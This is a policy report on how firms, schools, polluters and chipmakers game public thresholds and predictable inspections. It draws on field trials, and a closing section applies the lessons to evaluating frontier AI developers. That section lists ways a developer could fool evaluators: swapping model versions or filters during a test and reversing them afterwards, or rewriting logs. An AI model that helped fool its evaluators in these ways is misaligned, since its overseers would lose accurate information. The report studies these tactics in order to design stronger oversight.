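In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the pattern using statewide data from a freedom of information request. In May, the state banned schools from re-scoring exams. In 2012, the city tried central marking at some schools, with teachers from other schools scoring the exams, and in 2013 it extended this to all schools. The table shows the estimated percentage of just-failing scores that markers lifted over the 65 line.

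| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools | Who marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Own school, re-scoring allowed |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Own school, re-scoring banned |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central marking in trial schools only |
| 2013 | None found | None found | Central marking everywhere |

The pass mark was public and stayed at 65 throughout, but the manipulation stopped when people who knew the students no longer decided the scores. Dee and colleagues only observed central marking after the earlier ban and the bad publicity, so they could not say whether it would have been enough by itself. Still, the 2012 comparison is good evidence that central marking removed the manipulation that remained after the ban. The *Journal*'s exposé also shows that a public line can help outsiders detect manipulation, because they know where to look for a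 pile-up of scores.

Honest marking also led to real improvement. The reforms cut the first-time pass rate among students near the line by 27 percentage points, but after two years the reduction was only 11 points because many students had studied again and passed a resit. The share who reached at least 70 within two years rose by almost 10 points. But honest marking badly hurt some students. Dee and colleagues estimated that having a score lifted over the line raised a student's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 10 points, probably because these students moved on without mastering the basics.

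### Firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how these laws had changed the mix of firm sizes. They modelled how large firms would have been without the laws, then calculated the burden that would explain the difference. They estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

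The harm to the economy depends heavily on how wages respond. In an earlier version of the paper, which used data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the loss was less than 1% of national income if wages could adjust freely, and more than 5% if they could not fall. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

The size distribution alone can't show whether firms were gaming the rule, because different responses can all reduce the number of firms reporting 50 or more employees. An owner might turn away a fiftieth worker, which is a real change, though not one the lawmakers wanted. An owner might also hire the worker and report 49, which manipulates the count, or split one business into two companies of 30, which changes little beyond the legal structure. To tell these responses apart, a researcher would need something like payroll records that the owner could not adjust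 to appear under the threshold.

Chips designed to perform just under an export limit raise the same difficulty. They really are different products, but they may still be very useful to the buyer.

A French law of 2019 softened some of the thresholds, so that duties begin only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for several years. The thresholds remain, but a growing firm takes less risk in crossing one briefly.

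### Cycling's blood limit

In 1997, the International Cycling Union began temporarily barring male riders from racing if their haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, was above 50%. Riders could raise their haematocrit with the drug EPO, which improves endurance but thickens the blood and can cause clots. Laboratories could not yet detect EPO directly, so officials presented the limit as a health measure.

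Former professional cyclists later described using the 50% hematocrit limit as a target. They took EPO until they were close to it and diluted their blood with saline if they expected a test. Dilution lowers the reading without undoing the doping, so it is clearly manipulation.

The evidence is weaker than in the Regents case. It is mainly confessions and testimony, which show that some riders did this but not how many, and the riders who confessed may not be typical. Even a spike in readings at 49% would be hard to interpret, because some people have naturally high haematocrit and the rule removed riders above the line.

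The limit may also have made riders safer without stopping doping. If a rider who would otherwise have raced at 58% kept himself at 49%, his blood was less dangerous, though he was still cheating. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the rule was meant to protect riders' health or to prevent doping.

In 2008, the Union introduced the biological passport, which compares a rider's blood values with that rider's own earlier values. Riders no longer had one shared number to aim for, although a careful cheat could still try to keep each change small.

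### A car test that everyone knew

The European Union's old laboratory test for cars followed a public procedure in which a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on rollers. The results determined cars' fuel-consumption labels and, after the EU announced a carbon standard in 2007, whether each manufacturer's fleet complied. No manufacturer met the standard then, and if they had not changed their fleets, the average fine would have been €1,250 per car.

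Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared these laboratory ratings with what drivers used on the road. Their data came from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers entered their mileage each time they filled up. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. For each car they calculated

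gap = (road consumption − laboratory consumption) ÷ laboratory consumption

A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that actually uses 6 therefore has a gap of 50%.

The gap between cars' official and on-road fuel consumption was around 12% for the oldest cars in the data, stayed between 12% and 20% until 2006, and then rose to almost 55% for cars released in 2014. It grew substantially for every large manufacturer. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

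Some of the improvement was real. Fuel consumption on the road fell from 6.5 to 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres between 2008 and 2014, because manufacturers adopted better technology as well as gaming the test. But the laboratory ratings greatly overstated this progress.

Reynaert and Sallee could not watch the tests, so they inferred gaming mainly from the timing. They found similar results after controlling for other explanations, such as changes in traffic, car models or annual distance driven. Allowing for the age of the cars reduced the estimated rise from 41 to 34 percentage points. Company-car drivers may drive differently from other people, especially when their employer pays for the fuel, but this would explain the trend only if the difference had grown over the years.

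The manufacturers paid the facilities that ran the tests, an arrangement that also caused trouble among factory auditors in Gujarat. According to industry accounts, manufacturers could tape over the test car's seams, remove its mirrors and over-inflate its tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently during the test's series of speeds.

Reynaert and Sallee's simulations found that buyers gained on balance from gaming when a strict standard applied. Gaming saved manufacturers money, and the savings lowered prices by more than the false ratings cost buyers through bad choices. Reynaert and Sallee estimated the climate damage at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. When a rule protects third parties, regulators can't count on customers to expose gaming.

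Volkswagen's deception was more direct. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars released far more nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted this, so the evidence doesn't rest on statistical inference. The deception came to light after researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

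From 2017, the EU replaced its old laboratory procedure for car emissions and added road tests for some pollutants, while keeping the limits public. Traffic and weather vary on a road, which makes it harder to tune a car for one known test sequence.

### Rating models that issuers could run

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could run the rating agencies' models themselves before asking for a rating. A bank could enter a mix of loans, see how much of the package would earn the top grade, and swap loans until that share rose.

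Some of those swaps could have made the package safer, but others could have exploited what the model left out. If a model uses only borrowers' average credit score, it gives the same rating to a pool in which everyone scores 700 and a pool in which half score 580 and half score 820, although the weaker half of the second pool may be much more likely to default. A bank that knows this can buy cheap, risky loans and offset them with a few very good ones.

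It is hard to say how much this contributed to the disaster. Many top-rated mortgage securities failed, which could be because banks gamed the models, because the models were wrong about house prices, or because the agencies were generous to the banks that paid them. The failures alone can't separate these causes, so they are weaker evidence about gaming than the car data.

The United States responded with a 2010 law that required rating agencies to disclose more about their methods, not less, so that investors could check the ratings. Disclosure helps if the main problem was flattering ratings or errors, but it does less to stop an issuer from searching for risks that a model doesn't measure.

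### Air monitors that ran every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether each county's air meets national standards. Filter-based monitors for fine particles need a lot of manual work, so many run only every third or sixth day. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on a six-day cycle and $41,000 with daily monitoring. For years, the agency published the monitoring dates online before each year began.

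Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare particle pollution on days when these monitors ran and days when they didn't, at 1,193 sites on the six-day cycle from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It was flat across the five days off and dropped sharply on the monitored day.

The gap was larger than average, exceeding 7%, when a county's fine-particle reading in the previous month had been above the annual standard.

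When the EPA retired a monitor, pollution rose on what would have been monitored days and barely changed on the others. So polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days. But if pollution is 1.6% lower on one day in six, the true average falls by less than 0.3% while the recorded average falls by 1.6%. Most of the recorded improvement is therefore false, even though nobody tampered with a reading.

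Zou suspected that local governments contributed to this, since they follow air quality daily and bear the consequences of breaching the standard. They also issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy when pollution is likely to be high, and he found that these were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. This is direct evidence of strategic timing, though the excess amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined.

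The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found worse air when monitors were off, using data from 2014 to 2020. At sites that ran every third day, the inspectors estimated that pollution was about 9% higher on the days off, whereas Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The inspectors' result was inconclusive at sites that ran every sixth day, where Zou had found his main effect.

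Zou's measure seems better suited to the question. The inspectors' pollution estimates combined satellite data, weather and readings from ground monitors, so switching a monitor off might have affected the estimate. Zou deliberately used less processed satellite data. The inspectors also found a 4% gap at daily monitors, which have no scheduled days off, so the calendar can't explain it. Whatever caused that gap may also have contributed to the 9%. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand of the Inspector General's office repeated that the analysis had not shown malicious behaviour.

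The inspectors recommended that the EPA give the calendar only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and the EPA agreed. This may do little, because anyone who learns two consecutive monitoring dates can work out the rest by counting, and the local agencies that still receive the calendar are part of the governments whose role Zou questioned. Daily monitoring would eliminate unmonitored days but cost roughly twice as much per site as the six-day cycle. The inspectors' other recommendation, that the EPA regularly compare monitor readings with independent pollution data, would at least make gaming easier to find.

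### Cases with little or no gaming

New York City's pupils also take maths and English exams from the third to the eighth grade. These have published pass marks and serious consequences, but the state marks them centrally. Dee and colleagues looked for a jump at the pass mark, using the same method they had applied to the city's Regents exams, and their estimate was very small and statistically insignificant. A public pass mark with high stakes did not produce a visible pile-up when schools could not adjust the scores.

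The Regents data also suggest that higher stakes do not necessarily lead to more gaming. Schools manipulated 60% of just-failing scores before federal and city programmes began to judge them partly on exam results during the 2000s, and 42% afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets manipulated 44.1% of such scores, and schools that had met theirs manipulated 43.8%. In an experiment that randomly offered some schools bonuses for better results, the rate was 41% in those schools and 44% in the others.

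Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers who manipulated scores were mostly trying to help their students, and that manipulation had become a norm among some groups of markers. It persisted in subjects where the same teachers stayed at the school, but where all of them had left, past rates of manipulation predicted little about later ones. An organisation could therefore remove every bonus tied to a test and still have staff who adjust a borderline result out of sympathy for their colleagues.

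The Dutch fuel data also include a stable period. The European car test had been public for about a decade before the carbon standard, and its results appeared on consumer labels, so manufacturers already had a commercial reason to do well on it. Yet the gap between laboratory and road results changed little until 2007. This shows that publishing the test was not enough to cause the later surge, although manufacturers may have been gaming it by a steady amount before then.

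Zou ran several checks where he expected no gaming. Pollution did not follow the six-day cycle around monitors that ran every day. More than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants mostly followed the six-day calendar, but those pollutants had no national limit, and he found no gap there either. He also found none when a county's air was well within the standard. These results make it unlikely that an unrelated six-day rhythm caused the main finding. They also indicate that most places had no reason to respond to the calendar most of the time.

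Switching off a monitor on a high-pollution day is a cruder trick and appears to be uncommon. An EPA analysis of data from 2002 to 2018, cited by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were offline more often on high-pollution days. Some sites will show this pattern by chance in a search this large, and equipment may also fail more often in bad conditions.

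In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether air-quality monitors tended to stop working on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They started with a Jersey City monitor that people suspected officials of switching off during a 2013 traffic jam. It collected 33% fewer samples on days with forecast alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

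The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, has a public rule for missing data. Zou told Resources, an environmental economics magazine, that if a plant's data fall below a required level of completeness, the EPA fills the gap with the highest value from the recent past. Switching off the monitor therefore makes the plant look dirtier, so a plant that knows the rule has more reason to keep its monitor running. Zou said that plants comply with the data requirements at a very high rate, but he had no comparison with similar plants under a more lenient rule.

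## Field experiments with random, unannounced and independent inspection

Records of past gaming rarely show which change to an inspection system would have stopped it, because several things usually change at once. In a field trial, researchers change the inspections for a randomly chosen group and keep the existing ones for everyone else. If the two groups then behave differently, the new inspections are probably the reason.

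Several trials have tested features that are often grouped together as tougher inspection: surprise, independence and discretion. Inspectors are independent if their income does not depend on pleasing the party they inspect, and they have discretion if they can choose whom to visit instead of following a fixed list or a lottery. An inspector can have any of these without the others. For example, a consultant on a factory's payroll could still arrive unannounced.

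### Auditors who no longer worked for the factory

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

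The court had included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking the readings.

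Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit audits. For two years, 233 randomly chosen factories came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
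- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

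Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect anyone to check their work. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did.

The false reports clustered just below the legal limit. The table shows the percentage of particle readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

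| Factories | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

A second measurement of the same chimneys showed no cluster just under the limit, so the cluster in the auditors' reports did not come from factories cleaning their emissions just enough to comply. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper for auditors than properly measuring a very low one.

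Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more violations under the new ones, so the change can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, since the same factories had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

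But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because those slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

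Every factory under the new rules was subject to all of them, so the trial can't separate their effects. The sample was too small to test the rules individually, and some would probably have failed alone. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing numbers if there had been no back-checks. Even with back-checks, they would still have competed for clients who wanted lenient reports unless they were assigned at random.

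There is some evidence about the separate parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at factories under these rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That comparison is not randomised, so anything else that changed for those factories at the same time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a recent back-check of one of their clients, perhaps because they realised those factories might be checked too.

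Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could still switch on its pollution controls for the day. Only the new system's back-checks, which were meant to catch dishonest auditors, were unannounced. The trial is therefore strong evidence for making auditors independent and checking their work, but it provides little evidence on whether auditors should arrive unannounced.

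### Where to send the inspectors

The Gujarat regulator also had its own inspectors and normally chose which factories they visited. In a trial that ran alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled the rate of inspection at a group of factories. The extra visits had to go to factories chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

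The extra visits looked like a success by bureaucratic measures. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that factories in the trial group were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution rules. But the regulator found no more extreme polluters, the factories that emitted at least five times the limit. It reserved its costly penalties mainly for these factories, so the average inspection in the trial group cost the factory about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere.

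When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues used a model of the regulator's choices to simulate other ways of assigning the same number of inspections. They estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have.

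This was true even though the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted. Suppose that 10 factories out of 100 are dirty enough for serious punishment, and the regulator can make 20 visits. Random visits will find two of them on average, while an inspector whose suspicions are right only 30% of the time will find six. When most of the harm comes from a few places, using poor information can still be much better than choosing at random.

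The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the trial, so it is less certain than the finding that random visits did little. When inspectors choose where to go, factories they rarely visit may work out that they can pollute a little more, and dirty factories may learn which signs attract attention. A two-year comparison may not reveal these effects. To counter them, a regulator could keep some visits random, as in the partly random audits in He's simulation, and let inspectors choose the rest.

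### Fish sellers who learned the timetable

A field experiment in Chile directly tested surprise inspections. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduces. Hake is cheap and popular, and the ban was hard to enforce because small-scale fishermen land the fish at night in hundreds of scattered villages. The government therefore decided to target the stalls where people buy it.

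*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a 2015 trial covering 280 outdoor markets in five regions. Stallholders travel between markets in groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one neighbourhood on Sunday and Wednesday and in another on Tuesday and Friday. Government inspectors visited 83 of the 106 circuits. They came on a consistent weekly schedule in 39 circuits and on varying days in the other 44, with the same number of visits per week. Separately, the researchers varied whether a circuit received one visit a week or several.

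A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake. These shoppers did not know which circuits were getting inspections, and the inspectors did not know they were part of an experiment.

The inspections reduced illegal sales, but where the schedule was predictable, sellers learned it and moved their sales to other days and markets, so the visits lost their effect over time. Unpredictable visits worked better. Sellers also hid the hake and kept it for customers who asked.

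More frequent visits backfired. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit has two opposite effects. It makes the seller expect more visits, but it also teaches the seller how inspectors search. If the seller hides the fish, the expected gain from a day's illegal sales is

gain = v − F × p × (1 − g) − c

where v is the profit from selling hake, F is the fine, p is the chance of a visit, g is the chance that the inspector misses the hidden fish, and c is the cost of hiding it.

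Suppose a seller can make $40 from banned fish, the fine is $200, and the seller expects a visit with a probability of 30%. Selling openly would bring an average fine of $60, so the seller obeys the ban. After a few visits, the seller notices that inspectors never look in a certain cooler and estimates that they would miss fish hidden there 70% of the time. The average fine is now $200 × 0.3 × 0.3 = $18. If hiding the fish costs $5, the seller would gain $17 on average and starts selling again.

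Doubling the chance of a visit to 60% would raise the average fine to $36 and make illegal sales unprofitable even for this experienced seller, so frequent visits aren't always counterproductive. In the researchers' simulation, frequent visits did worse than occasional ones for a period in the middle, when sellers who saw more inspectors had learned more. Frequent visits did better in the long run, once sellers had little left to learn. The trial covered only one month of the ban, so it observed only the short run.

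The case for unpredictability also depends on the number of inspectors. In the same model, a regulator with too few inspectors to deter sales everywhere may do better in the long run by openly concentrating on one market, much as Lazear's evaluator did better by announcing its tests when penalties were low.

The government also tried to enforce the rule by making it less profitable to break. In some neighbourhoods, it sent letters and put up posters asking people not to buy hake in September. In the 2019 version of their paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that this campaign had two-thirds of the benefit of the best inspection scheme. The government later expanded the campaign, which was easier to run than unpredictable inspections.

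Unannounced visits can also be easy to predict. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, used to make "random" visits between its regular surveys. According to Relias Media's *JCAHO's one concession*, these came at about the 18-month mark and focused on areas where hospitals in general had done badly the year before. A hospital that knew this could prepare for the likely timing and topics.

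### An audit that everyone expected

Inspection can work without surprise if preparing for it means obeying the rule. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages, where officials could steal money by claiming for materials or labour that the village never used. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects, but in some villages the chance of an audit rose to 100%.

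The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* makes clear that the government told the villages about this higher chance of an audit. To measure theft separately from the audits, engineers estimated the quantities and prices of everything that had gone into each road, and Olken compared these estimates with the villages' official accounts. Missing expenditure fell by eight percentage points in the villages that expected an audit, and the savings exceeded the cost of the audits. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average, reducing the theft of wages but not of materials.

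A Chilean stallholder could hide the fish before an inspector reached the stall. A village that had put too little stone into its road couldn't easily add more just before the audit, so the easiest way for it to prepare was to spend more of the money on the road.

Olken thought a guaranteed audit was unnecessary. He told Conner (2007) that a prominent letter warning of a 20% chance of an audit would make recipients of loans and grants more accountable. That may be right, but the trial compared only audit probabilities of 4% and 100%.

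### Why surprise made little difference in Danish hospitals

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), the trial that compared the two kinds of visit most directly, found almost no difference between them. Denmark had accredited all its hospitals since 2010, mostly through surveys whose dates the hospitals knew in advance. Critics argue that hospitals perform better than usual during such surveys, and the trial tested whether surprise visits would reveal more problems.

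Twenty-three of the country's 30 public hospitals took part, and each received a date for a meeting with the surveyors. All of them expected the survey in the two days before that meeting. The surveyors came then to 11 hospitals, but arrived about three months early at the other 12. At each hospital, a doctor and a nurse assessed 113 indicators of organisation, continuity of care and patient safety.

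Hospitals fell short on 4.0% of measurements in the unannounced visits and 3.5% in the announced ones. After adjustment, the unannounced visits found 0.6 percentage points more problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more. Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 5 points, so the result is evidence against a large effect but can't exclude a small one.

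The trial produced 16,202 measurements from only 23 hospitals. Wards in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, and the resemblance was much stronger than the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. The trial was therefore less precise than the number of measurements suggests, because its precision depended more on the number of hospitals.

The most likely reason for the small difference is that the hospitals had little reason to prepare. Under an agreement made before the trial, the results would stay private and could not affect accreditation. Managers who expected a survey may have carried on as usual, in which case announced and unannounced surveys would have found much the same thing. Ehlers and colleagues had heard rumours that some hospitals had deliberately done nothing to prepare, but could not confirm them.

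The hospitals also met about 96% of the standards under either kind of visit, which left little room for a difference. Denmark monitors its hospitals unusually closely, and Ehlers and colleagues describe the pass threshold as relatively low. Unannounced visits might reveal more where performance is worse or standards are harder to meet.

The visits may also have been less of a surprise than they seem. The 12 hospitals did not know that surveyors would come early, but they knew that a survey was due within a few months, and any improvements they had already made would have counted. The trial compared a visit on the expected date with one three months earlier, not with an inspection that a hospital had no reason to expect.

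By contrast, an earlier pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, indicated that more organisations would fail if surveyors came at short notice. The Danish trial is better evidence because it randomised the hospitals, but its inspections carried no consequences, so it is a poor guide to inspections that can close a ward or block a product.

### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

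Frontier AI has far fewer subjects than most of these trials. METR counted twelve published safety frameworks, while the trials covered 473 factories in Gujarat and 280 markets in Chile. An evaluator could visit every developer, so choosing which company to inspect would matter less than choosing which models, risks and dates to examine. The Gujarat results suggest using whatever evaluators know about where the danger lies, even if that knowledge is poor.

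A similar trial among AI developers would provide little evidence because there are so few of them. Suppose six developers moved to a new inspection system and six stayed under the old one, and evaluators later found false reporting at one developer in the new system and three in the old. Even if the new system made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 27% of the time. AI regulators will probably have to borrow evidence from other fields or rely on detailed case studies.

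Random assignment of auditors would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and any of them could do much the same job at any factory. AI evaluators are few, and they may need months to learn how a company's models and internal tools work. For audits that take a lot of time or money to start, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. But an evaluator who works with a company for years may become reluctant to upset it. Central payment and back-checks don't require a large pool of auditors, but the back-checkers must not want the company's business. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks could never audit the same factories.

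Companies and evaluators both learn from repeated contact. Chilean stallholders adapted within weeks using only their own experience. An AI developer also has technical staff who can study every past test and record what the evaluators asked for and overlooked. Running the same tests more often may mainly give the developer more chances to learn them. The Chilean result is a reason to vary the test method as well as the date.

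Penalties seem to have mattered in all the trials where researchers could observe them. Factories in Gujarat cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty, whereas Danish hospitals had nothing at stake. Without a penalty, an independent evaluation of an AI model would still inform the public, but these trials give little reason to expect that it would change the developer's conduct. Under a strict release gate, the stakes might be much higher than in any of the trials, since a failed test could delay a product worth billions of dollars. That would give developers more reason to fix problems, but also more reason to pressure or deceive evaluators.

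The value of surprise depends on how quickly a company can change what the evaluator sees. Some parts of an AI system are like the hidden fish, because a developer can tighten a filter, change a model's instructions or give the evaluator a different version within minutes, then reverse the change after the visit. Security habits, such as limiting who can copy a model's files, can also improve for a day. Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself usually takes further training, so a few days' notice makes less difference there. Records of how a company trained and tested a model are more like the Indonesian roads, because the work is finished before the auditor arrives. However, a company could delete or rewrite its logs much more easily than a village could rebuild a road.

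## Policy histories: limits on AI chip exports and secret bank stress tests

When companies adapt to a rule, a regulator can change the rule as well as the inspections. The United States has done this several times with its limits on AI chip exports, which have been public and numerical from the start. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, designed new products to fit under those limits. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead kept part of the method for its annual stress tests secret, and the banks went to court to make it reveal more.

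### Two conditions, and chips that met only one

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is how many trillion operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the data transfer limit.

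The speed of this link matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly share intermediate results. If the link is slow, the chips spend more time waiting.

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing score but a link speed of 400. In 2023 it likewise cut the link speed of its newer H100 from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800.

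| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Score per mm² of chip | Licence under the 2022 rule? | Licence under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H800 had more than three times the computing score in the rule, and Nvidia could sell it freely because of its slower link.

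Chinese buyers kept most of what they needed for training. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time. DeepSeek's engineers largely overcame the slower link, though they had to put a lot of work into reducing how much data the chips exchanged.

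### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped link speed from the test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either a limit on computing score, renamed "total processing performance", or a new limit on performance density.

Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density limit to catch the A800 and H800. In fact, both chips scored above 4,800, so removing the link condition was enough to catch them. The density limit closed a different gap, in which a buyer could combine many small chips that each scored below the limit. It uses the formula

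performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Suppose a company designs a 200-square-millimetre chip that scores 1,700. Three of these chips would total 5,100, more than a single A100 scores. But the 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. This chip's density is 8.5, so the company would still need a licence to export it.

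The rule also had a lower tier. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the chips in this tier as less powerful but still able to train large AI systems. A data-centre chip fell into it if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its published specifications list 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and it uses the same 814-square-millimetre chip design as the H100:

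total processing performance = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's score was therefore 1.3% below 2,400. Because the score was above 1,600, the density also had to be below 3.2, and it was about 9% below. Keeping the H100's large chip while disabling much of its computing power helped keep the density low, since unused silicon still counts towards the area.

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, and it would take nearly seven H20s to match the computing score of one H100. But the H20 was slightly better at some of the work of running a finished model. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and the speed of this reading often limits how fast it can generate text for a single user. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the H100 could read 3,350. With a model that takes up 70 gigabytes,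 the H20 could therefore read all the parameters at most about 57 times per second, compared with about 48 for the H100.

### Redrawing the line again

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular export threshold and it enabled China to do AI, she would restrict its export the next day. Nvidia sold its H20 chip in China during 2024 anyway, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that the new requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

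The government changed its policy again within months. In July 2025, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In January 2026, the Bureau said it would review applications to sell China chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a score of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

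The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so the later limits fill the gap that the H20 revealed. But the limit on computing performance is much higher because policy changed. The government became willing to license chips far above the old limit, so nobody had to engineer around it anymore.

### Whether designing to a limit is gaming

Nvidia broke no rule with any of these chips, and it openly said the A800 met the export test. Researchers therefore don't have to infer its intention from a statistical pattern, as they did with the French firms that reported 49 employees.

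Whether a change counts as gaming, however, depends on whether the risk fell as the rule's makers wanted. If the government wanted to make it much harder for China to train advanced models, the H800 is a clear case of gaming. The change took the chip out of the controlled category, but buyers could still use it to train such models. Officials seem to have seen it this way too, since in the 2023 revision they named the A800 and H800 as chips they meant to catch.

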